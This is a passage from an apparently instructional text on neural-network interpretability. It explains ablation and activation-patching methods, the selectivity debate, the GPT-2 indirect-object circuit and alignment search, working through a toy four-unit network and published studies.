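Zero and mean ablation differ less in some other networks. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) removed randomly chosen attention neurons from four transformers. They compared these two methods with "peak ablation", which replaces a unit's activation with its most common value. With half the neurons removed, Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 51.3% of the time with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation, down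 from 60.1% when intact. In an image model, the results of the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. Most of the attention neurons have activations centred on zero, so the three replacement values are often nearly the same. Resampling was much more damaging in Mistral, with accuracies of 18% to 27%, but Pochinkov and colleagues used activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which is harsher than resampling from ordinary inputs for the task.

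*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, the 2018 paper by Ari Morcos and colleagues that supplied the class selectivity index, compared replacing activations with zero and with their mean in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Setting channels to their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, so the researchers used zero throughout. A likely reason for the difference is that these networks replace every negative activation with 0, so their later layers often receive that value. Neither zero nor the mean is a safe default for all networks, and a reported effect is hard to interpret without knowing which replacement value was used.

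### Ablating the four-unit network

The four-unit network computes s = 2·min(1, u1 + u2) + 0·u3 − u4, and both its margins are 1 when it is intact. Zeroing u1 alone changes nothing. When a = 1, u2 is still 1, so min(1, u1 + u2) is still 1, and when a = 0, u1 was already 0. The same is true of zeroing u2 alone. A researcher who zeroed the units one at a time would therefore be unable to distinguish u1 and u2, which the network uses, from u3, which it ignores.

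Zeroing both units leaves s = −1 on every input, so the network always answers "0" and is wrong whenever a = 1. The network needs at least one of the two units, but either one is enough.

Mean ablation sets u1 to 0.5. When a = 1, the sum is 1.5, the cap reduces it to 1, and the margin stays at 1. When a = 0, the sum is 0.5 instead of 0, so s = 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 and the margin falls from 1 to 0, a tie. Mean ablation thus detects u1, but zeroing the unit removes just as much information and does no harm, so by Li and Janson's reasoning the entire loss comes from spoofing. If both units take their means, the sum is always 1, so the network always answers "1" and now gets a = 0 wrong.

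| Ablation | Margin on a = 1 | Margin on a = 0 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | n/a |
| u1 or u2 set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| u1 or u2 set to its mean, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| u1 or u2 resampled | 1 | 1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| u1 and u2 set to 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| u1 and u2 set to their means | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| u1 and u2 set to 0.25 each | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u3 set to any value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| u4 set to 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
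| u4 set to its mean, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three ways of ablating the pair have the same average effect, but they damage different inputs. Replacing the units with zeros makes the network fail when a = 1, while replacing them with their means makes it fail when a = 0. Setting each unit to 0.25, one of the optimal choices, gives a score of 0 on both inputs, so the network has no preference for either answer, which is the most reasonable result once it has lost all usable information about a.

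Zeroing u4 raises the margin on a = 1 from 1 to 2 and lowers the margin on a = 0 from 1 to 0, so the average effect is zero. Setting u4 to its mean changes nothing, because u4 is always 1. Mean ablation removes only a unit's variation across inputs and leaves its constant contribution, while zero ablation removes both. Whether u4 is important therefore depends on whether a fixed offset counts as part of the computation.

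### Inferring function from a deficit

Neuroscientists have long studied what a brain region does by observing the effects of damage to it. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the example of the patient H.M., whose surgeons removed tissue from his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. The surgery severely impaired his ability to form new memories, and researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for forming them.

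A deficit on one task may mean only that the damage was extensive, so researchers test several tasks. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, defines a *dissociation* as a lesion that impairs function A but not function B. A dissociation is only suggestive, because A may simply be the harder task and so the first to suffer from any damage. In a *double dissociation*, a lesion somewhere else impairs B but not A, and difficulty alone can't easily explain both results. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it. Researchers have also looked for dissociations between cognitive domains in language models, as the discussion of contribution maps describes.

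A double dissociation does not establish that either function is located in the lesioned part. In the four-unit network, zeroing u1 and u2 together makes the network fail on a = 1 without affecting a = 0. Zeroing u4 leaves the output undecided on a = 0 and correct on a = 1. u4 has the same value on every input, so it can't recognize anything. It sets the threshold that the other units' contribution has to exceed. Someone who saw only the ablation results could wrongly conclude that the network has one module for recognizing ones and another for recognizing zeros.

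Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, obtained a similar result in a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early video-game console and removed its transistors one at a time to see whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some others stopped only one game when removed, because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and the games use different operations. No transistor is specialized for a game, though someone interpreting the lesions naively would find a "Donkey Kong transistor" and a "Space Invaders transistor".

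Jonas and Kording say their lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. But they argue that even when a lesion eliminates a function, it is hard to infer what the damaged part contributes to computation in general, and that finding where a function is located is only a first step towards understanding the system.

Inferring the site of damage from a symptom is also risky. After neurologists found that damage to Broca's area disturbs speech production, some assumed that anyone with those symptoms must have damage there. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* points out that when a function depends on a distributed system, the symptom shows only that some part of the system is damaged. A lesion can also cut the connection between two healthy regions. An ablation directly establishes that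 a particular network does worse on the tested inputs when a unit's output is replaced with a particular stand-in value. Any claim about what the unit computes needs further evidence, such as which inputs activate it and what it sends to later units.

### The dispute over selective units

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested a version of an assumption many researchers once held, that a unit which responds strongly to one class must be important for recognizing that class. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They zeroed units one at a time and compared the increase in loss with each unit's class selectivity.

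A unit's selectivity and the effect of removing it were almost unrelated in the digit network, with a rank correlation of 0.095, and removing many highly selective units had hardly any effect. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to have a larger effect. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers there was no relationship.

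*On the importance of single directions for generalization* also found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing, lost accuracy faster than normal ones as the researchers zeroed more units. Among 200 networks with the same design and CIFAR-10 training data, the five that did best on new images were more robust to ablation than the five that did worst. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. The paper suggests that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying them may give a misleading picture of how networks work.

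Later in 2018, Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that averaging over all classes was hiding the effect. They studied AlexNet, an older image network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50 points.

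Both sides could be right, because a loss of 23 points on one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zeroing also biases such a comparison, because it changes a selective unit's output on fewer photographs. A unit that responds only to beds is already at 0 on most photographs, so setting it to 0 has no effect on them, whereas zeroing an unselective unit affects nearly all photographs.

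In the layer that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, more than half the units lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed individually. The largest of 365 class drops will be large partly by chance, so they compared the units with random directions. They rotated the layer's activation space at random, zeroed one of the new directions and rotated the space back. This lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a real unit did, which supports the view that individual units specialize.

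They also removed units cumulatively, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number at random made a negligible difference. The gap is partly due to the procedure, which selects units for the damage their removal does. Still, the result shows that a network can depend on a small group of units for a class.

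What a unit responds to only moderately predicted what its removal would damage. A classifier that used each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes correctly identified the worst-hit class for 38% of units, which is far better than guessing. *Much Easier Said Than Done* later ablated groups of units in four image networks and also found only a weak relationship between the units that probes identify and those whose removal matters. Selectivity combined with average activity predicted the damage better. This makes sense because removing a very selective unit has little effect if the unit is almost always inactive.

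Results from language models were no more consistent. Leavitt and Morcos describe one study from 2019 in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. In another from the same year, removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected the model's ability to judge sentiment.

### Training selectivity up or down

Ablation can't settle whether networks *need* selective units, because the rest of a trained network developed in their presence. Removing one may do harm even if a network without any would have worked as well. It may also do no harm because another unit carries the same information, as with u1 and u2. For these reasons, Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), changed the training instead. They added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

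loss = classification error − α × mean class selectivity.

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it, so a single number controls how selective the units become.

The first test used ResNet18, an image network, on a reduced version of ImageNet. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy did not return to its original level until selectivity had fallen to 0.12. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and to about 25% at α = 5. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

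A network could in principle reduce the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of units, which a single-unit index would not detect. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combination of activations with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so the networks had not moved all their selectivity into such combinations.

These experiments give strong evidence that image networks can do well with much less selectivity than they normally develop. This is consistent with the finding about the bed unit, because a network can learn to recognize bedrooms without such a unit even though a particular trained network that has one depends on it. Only ablation tests that dependence.

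Researchers still did not know why training produces selective units. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity as ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers and settled at a lower level. Zeroing the most selective units in those layers generally did more damage during the early epochs than later. In the fully trained network, it did less damage than zeroing units at random.

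To test whether the early peak matters, Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty (α = −20) to the early and middle layers. The network did significantly worse throughout training when the penalty started at the beginning, but almost as well as normal when it started after one epoch or later. The selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network thus seem to be largely left over from a brief period when they were useful.

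It is less clear why they are useful then. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that an untrained network behaves almost like a single linear layer, so later layers can use crude class signals directly from earlier ones. Their results also come from only one kind of network and one dataset. The exception is the last group of layers, where selective units remain important throughout training, unsurprisingly, since these layers come just before the class prediction.

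### Removing units in pairs

Lesion studies in neuroscience have mainly perturbed one element at a time, as *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* observes, and so have most ablation studies. Single ablations miss redundancy, but removing two units together can reveal it. The test compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

interaction = effect of {u, v} − effect of u − effect of v.

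A positive interaction suggests that each unit compensates when the other is removed, but this test for redundancy also depends on the stand-in value. In the four-unit network, zero ablation gives an average interaction between u1 and u2 of 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the test detects the redundancy. Mean ablation gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which makes the two units look like independent contributors.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, tried this on a digit-recognition network with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Intact, it was right 94.6% of the time. Zeroing one unit at a time produced very uneven losses:

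- Unit 12 cost 44.5 points overall and more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9.
- Unit 19 cost 11.6 points, with by far the largest loss on the digit 1.
- Unit 6 cost only 1.4 points.
- Unit 3 cost 25.4 points overall but *improved* accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7.

When Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units, some joint effects exceeded the sum of the separate ones. Removing units 12 and 19 together made the network misread more than half of all sixes that it still read correctly after losing either unit alone. Both units evidently helped the network recognize sixes, although the single ablations had suggested that unit 19 mostly helped with ones. Removing a pair can also improve accuracy by more than the separate gains combined. Accuracy on fives rose by 5.16 points when units 5 and 10 were both removed, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points when each was removed alone.

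Redundancy can also involve three or more units, and a large network has too many combinations to test them all. Researchers can instead average a unit's effect over many combinations of other removed units, an approach that belongs with contribution maps. Self-repair further complicates ablation in language models. After an ablation, the effects of other units change and partly preserve the behaviour.

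Retraining can also repair the damage from ablation. Meyes and colleagues repeatedly removed filters from an important layer of VGG-19, a much larger image network, and retrained the network after each round. With about 80% of the layer's filters gone, the network still recovered to within 4 percentage points of its original accuracy. The filters were therefore necessary to the network as originally trained, but a network retrained without them could perform nearly as well.

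### Ablation in detection transformers

Hütten and colleagues applied the same approach to newer networks that find objects in photographs. Such a network must draw a box around each object (localization) and name the object (classification), so an ablation might affect one ability more than the other. They compared the original detection transformer, DETR, and two successors, Deformable DETR and DINO. In each kind of component, they set between 5% and 50% of the weights to zero, with 100 random selections at each level.

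DETR has an encoder, which processes the image, and a decoder, which produces the boxes and labels. Removing half the targeted weights from the encoder's attention layers lowered the localization score by 39 points and the classification score by 29. Removing the same share from the attention layers through which the decoder receives the encoder's output lowered localization by 26 points, but classification held steady until the highest level of damage. This is a partial single dissociation, though the classification score may miss some of the damage because it leaves out detections that match no object.

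The encoder result differs from what Hütten and colleagues had predicted. They expected the encoder's attention to be among the less sensitive parts because, in the original design study of DETR, leaving the encoder out before training lowered average precision by only 3.9 points. The two studies use different scores, but the contrast fits the distinction between the two meanings of ablation. A model can adapt during training to the lack of an encoder, but may have come to depend on the encoder if it is removed afterwards.

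Deformable DETR lost about half as much performance as DETR when its encoder was damaged, and DINO was the most resilient of the three. Removing 30% of the weights from the attention layers in any single DINO block had almost no effect. Hütten and colleagues attribute DINO's resilience to a training rule that links neighbouring decoder blocks and spreads information across them. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not train a version of DINO without that rule and the models differ in other ways.

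Removing all of DINO's content queries, the learned vectors that the decoder starts from, slightly improved the finished model, by 0.03 points on localization and 1.15 on classification. Hütten and colleagues then trained a new version with these vectors fixed at zero. It scored 81.1 on localization and 86.9 on classification, against 81.6 and 85.5 for a version with normal queries. They think that the queries help early in training and that the model later makes little use of them, much as Ranadive and colleagues concluded about selective units. The half-point difference in localization is weak evidence that the queries help early in training. There is stronger evidence that the model makes little use of them later, since the finished model works just as well without them.

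## Patching: replacing activations with values from another input

If ablating a unit makes a behaviour fail, the network was using the unit, but the failure alone doesn't show what information the unit supplied. Patching can narrow this down because the replacement value comes from a second input that differs from the first in a known way, whereas resample ablation takes it from a random input. If the output then changes to suit the second input, the unit passes on information about that difference.

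### The steps of a patch

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To find out which units supply the location, a researcher would:

1. Choose a base input, "The Colosseum is in", and a source input, "The Eiffel Tower is in".
2. Run the model on the source and store the activation of one unit.
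3. Run the model on the base, insert the stored activation in the same unit, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the output with the outputs of the two ordinary runs.

In a large model, patching one unit rarely changes the answer outright, so most studies measure how far it moves the logits. Let m be the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer, here "Paris" minus "Rome". The share of the gap that the patch closes is

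share = (m_patched − m_base) / (m_source − m_base).

If m is −4 on the Colosseum sentence, +4 on the Eiffel Tower sentence and −2 after the patch, the patch has closed 2/8 of the gap, or 25%. A negative share means the patch moved the output in the wrong direction, and a share above 100% means it moved the output further than replacing the whole input would.

Patching can only detect information that differs between the two inputs. If a city comes next in both inputs, a unit that signals "a city comes next" has about the same activation on each, so patching it changes almost nothing, even if ablating it would ruin the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* expresses this contrast with ablation as a formula.

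### Restoring and disrupting a behaviour

Researchers often use a clean input, which produces the behaviour they are studying, and a corrupted input, which does not. They can patch in either direction. Denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the unit is necessary for the behaviour.

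The two directions give different results for u1 in the four-unit network, where s = 2·min(1, u1 + u2) + 0·u3 − u4. Patching u1 from a = 1 into a = 0 raises the score from −1 to +1, so the answer flips from "0" to "1". Patching u1 from a = 0 into a = 1 is the same as zeroing it, and doesn't change the score because u2 is still 1. Flipping the answer in that direction requires patching u1 and u2 together.

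| Units patched | Score on a = 0, patched from a = 1 | Score on a = 1, patched from a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +1 |
| u1 or u2 | +1 | +1 |
| u1 and u2 | +1 | −1 |
| u3 or u4 | −1 | +1 |

A researcher who used only restoring patches would attribute the whole gap to u1, and one who used only disrupting patches would attribute none of it to u1. Some researchers call this an OR arrangement, since either unit is enough. In an AND arrangement, the output needs both units, so disrupting either one breaks the behaviour and restoring just one does nothing.

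### Indirect effects and interactions

Patching is closely related to causal mediation analysis, a method used in medical statistics. Suppose a drug causes headaches, the headaches lead patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their health. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's indirect effect, which passes through the aspirin (the mediator), from its direct effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this method to gender bias in language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

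Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The nurse said that". The model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's direct effect, they changed the word but held the neuron at its "nurse" value. To measure its indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and patched in the neuron's "man" value.

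Vig and colleagues found that, on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, patching the attention weights of only 10 of the model's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. Many heads reduced the total effect, partly cancelling the contributions of the others, so this result doesn't show that the other 134 had no effect.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions of patching measure different quantities. Write Y(x, M(x′)) for the output on input x when unit M has its value from input x′, and let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted one. Then

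restoring effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′),

disrupting effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)),

disrupting effect = restoring effect + interaction.

The interaction is the amount by which the unit's effect changes when the rest of the network also receives the clean input. For u1, with a = 1 as the clean input, the restoring effect is 1 − (−1) = 2 and the disrupting effect is 1 − 1 = 0, so the interaction is −2. The redundancy with u2 cancels the unit's effect entirely. (The terminology is treacherous here. Vig and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the restoring quantity, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for the disrupting one.)

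The interaction is zero if the effects of changing the unit and changing everything around it add up. Its size depends on how far the change of input moves the unit, how far it moves the rest of the network, and how nonlinear the later computation is between those states. Similar inputs therefore tend to give small interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by both effects. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts the correlation fell to about 0.5, and on one task in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Most studies now use disrupting patches, so their rankings include this interaction.

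### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known result from patching is a circuit, a set of connected units that together carry out a task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. One simple way to find it is to list the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

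Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the model preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56. Their source prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names. These prompts keep the grammar but contain no repeated name, so patching from them removes the information the task depends on.

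An ordinary patch does not show how a head affects the output, because the effect may pass through many later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which isolates the influence of a sender head on a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the new one, and record all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender at its value from the new prompt and every other head fixed at its original value.
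3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it compute as usual.

The receiver can be the final vector, from which the model computes its logits, or the query, key or value input to a later head. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can attend to, and the match between them sets the attention weights. The value determines what information the head copies.

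Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched the path from each head to the logits, and the margin fell most for three heads in layers 9 and 10. These *name mover heads* attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues passed many names through each head's weights. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads raised the margin, because these *negative name mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads protect the model from confident mistakes.

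The next receivers were the name movers' queries, on which four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a strong effect. These *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) attend to the second "John", and their output reduces the name movers' attention to the first "John". To find out what information this output contains, the researchers patched it from sentences that changed the repeated name or its position. Position mattered more than the name, as the margin was close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1 for the original name signal, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for an unrelated name. Reversing both signals changed the margin from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

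Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed two more types of head. *Duplicate token heads* attend from the second "John" to the first, and *induction heads* attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one. Patching the paths into the induction heads' keys then revealed *previous token heads*, which copy information about each word to the next position. The induction heads rely on this information to find the word after the first "John".

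| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" is repeated |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
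| Backup name mover | 8 | Replace the name movers after their ablation |

The margin was still 87% of the full model's when every head outside these 26 was set to its mean. This is good evidence that the circuit can do most of the task, but it doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared how the two performed. They performed similarly when the removed heads were a random subset or a whole type of head. But a search for the subsets that made them differ most found margins up to 3.09 apart, so heads outside the circuit can matter a great deal in some conditions. The study also left out the model's MLP layers, which transform the vector at each position separately, even though the model can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are ablated.

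The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a weakness in the model. Since the model relies on detecting a repeated name, a sentence that also repeats "Mary" should confuse it. Adding "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time. Adding a similar sentence about John, as a control, made it do so 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

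Four years later, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same heads in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts. One name mover ranked first by restoring effect (2.575) but twelfth by disrupting effect (0.294). The nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads showed the opposite pattern. All nine were in the top 26 by disrupting effect, but only one was in the top 26 by restoring effect, because these heads' output matters only when other heads also receive their usual input. Someone who patched in only one direction would therefore misjudge part of the circuit.

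The choice of source prompt mattered too. Using prompts that only swapped the two names, so that a name was still repeated, would have left all four induction heads out of the top 26, even with disrupting patches. Groups of heads also interact. Patching all 144 heads from the three-name prompts lowered the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from patching only the circuit's 26 heads.

### Tracing facts

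In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching to look for where a language model stores a fact, such as the city a landmark is in. Their method, causal tracing, adds random noise to the model's representation of the landmark's name, so the model no longer gives the right city. It then restores the original activations at one location in the model at a time and measures how much the probability of the correct city recovers. Restoring MLP activations had the strongest effect in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues then changed facts by making a small (rank-one) edit to the weights of one of these MLP layers.

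Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit, although the success of these edits had seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were. Makelov and colleagues describe the result as showing that an edit can work even on weights where the fact supposedly isn't stored. A successful edit at a location is therefore poor evidence that the model stores the fact there. This doesn't invalidate the patches, since a location can pass on a fact during normal use even if an edit elsewhere could override it.

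### Estimating patches with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every unit and every pair of inputs, which becomes expensive in models with millions of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if the unit's activation changed slightly:

estimated effect = (source activation − base activation) × gradient at the base.

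For a unit whose activation is a vector, the multiplication is a dot product. The method takes one run on the source, one on the base, and one backward pass for the gradients, however many units there are. Its weakness is that it assumes the gradient stays constant between the base activation and the source activation.

The four-unit network violates that assumption. When a = 1, the sum u1 + u2 is 2, above the cap of 1, so a slight change in either unit leaves the score unchanged and both gradients are 0. Attribution patching therefore predicts no effect from patching both units from a = 0, but the score falls by 2. When a = 0, each gradient is 2, so attribution patching correctly predicts an effect of +2 for u1 alone but predicts +4 for both units, twice the real effect.

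Integrated gradients, an alternative that takes more compute, averages the gradient over steps between the two activations. As u1 and u2 fall together from 1 to 0, each gradient is 0 for the first half and 2 for the second, so it averages 1. Each unit changes by −1, so its estimated effect is −1, and the two estimates add up to the correct −2. Vaidyanathan and colleagues still used exact patching throughout, because they wanted to study the effects without approximation error. A gradient estimate is most useful for choosing which units to patch exactly, though units that look unimportant may still be redundant ones like u1 and u2.

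### Testing for a stated algorithm

Patching can also test a complete hypothesis about how a network computes its answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the algorithm's intermediate sum comes from the source and everything else from the base, the answer is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A researcher patches the suspected location and checks whether the network also outputs 12. A location that held only x would give 9, and one that held the final answer would give 15.

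In this setting a patch is usually called an interchange intervention. The interchange accuracy is the share of base–source pairs on which the patched network gives the same answer as the algorithm. For the four-unit network, the simplest algorithm stores the input a in one variable and outputs it, so after a patch the answer should match the source. Patching u1 gives the right answer on three of the four pairs, failing only on base 1 with source 0, so its accuracy is 75%. Patching u1 and u2 together gives 100%. Patching u3 or u4 gives 50%, the lowest possible for any unit here, because two of the pairs have the same base and source, so patching changes nothing.

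Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words such as "every", "some" and "not". A network based on BERT was right on 88.5% of test examples, and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on 46.3%. They tested the hypothesis that a network first works out the relation between matching phrases, such as the two sentences' objects, and then combines these relations into the answer. They swapped activations between all pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set within which every swap gave the answer the hypothesis predicted. For nearly all types of phrase, BERT had sizeable sets, while the LSTM's were much smaller.

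They also trained probes on the same activations in BERT. The probes could decode the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location tested, and correcting for memorization with a control task made no real difference. The swaps worked at only a few locations. This pattern would arise if the probes were decoding information that the network doesn't use, as in u3.

### Searching for directions

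Swapping whole units fails if the network spreads a variable across several of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h2 = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

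and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If h1 held the first input, patching it should make both inputs 1 and the answer "true". But the patched h1 is 0.60 and h2 is still 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer is "false". If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and restores the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is correct. The network does store each input separately, but along directions that don't line up with its units.

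Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer, a hypothesised algorithm and the number of dimensions for each variable. The search rotates the activations, replaces the chosen coordinates with those from the source, rotates the result back and compares the network's output with the algorithm's. It repeatedly adjusts the rotation to reduce the error, without changing the network's weights. Researchers judge the final rotation by its interchange accuracy.

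One test used a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true when the objects match within both pairs or within neither. The search found directions for the two comparisons with up to 100% interchange accuracy, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. In a second test, on BERT, the search found what looked like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", again with 100% accuracy. But further searching split this variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The perfect score therefore did not show that BERT had computed the relation at that point, because later layers could have computed it from the two words.

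In the original method, the researcher chooses the number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this choice with a mask learned along with the rotation, and applies the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters.

### Dormant pathways and inflated effects

Searching for a direction introduces a risk that whole-unit patching doesn't have. Makelov and colleagues showed that a search can combine two useless directions into one that appears to work. The first differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies between normal inputs. To patch along a unit-length direction v, a researcher computes

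new activation = base activation + (source projection − base projection) × v,

where a projection is the amount of v in an activation. If v mixes the two useless directions, the first makes the projections differ, and the patch then also moves the activation along the second, which changes the output.

Units u3 and u4 are such a pair. Patching either or both leaves the score unchanged. Patching from a = 1 into a = 0 only along the direction v = (1, −1)/√2, in which u3 rises and u4 falls equally, does change it. The projection onto v is 0 for the source and −1/√2 for the base, so the patch adds 0.5 to u3 and subtracts 0.5 from u4. This raises the score from −1 to −0.5, closing a quarter of the gap, although neither unit passes any information about a to the output.

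Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had not found to matter for the indirect object task. Alignment search found a direction there that seemed to carry the position of the names. Patching that direction lowered the margin by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its reduction falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues connect the problem to Hase's result, because a rank-one edit can also work through a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

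Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues partly concede the first point in a footnote to the original paper, where they say the distinction is artificial in their toy network because rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction the genuine one. They add that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. The comparison with the whole layer is useful even to readers who reject the word "illusion", because it shows that the whole layer was not passing on the effect attributed to part of it.

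In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask why patching a learned direction so often has more effect than patching the whole state that contains it. They prove that if a researcher splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the four-unit network, patching along the other diagonal of u3 and u4, where both rise together, lowers the score by 0.5 and exactly cancels the gain of 0.5.

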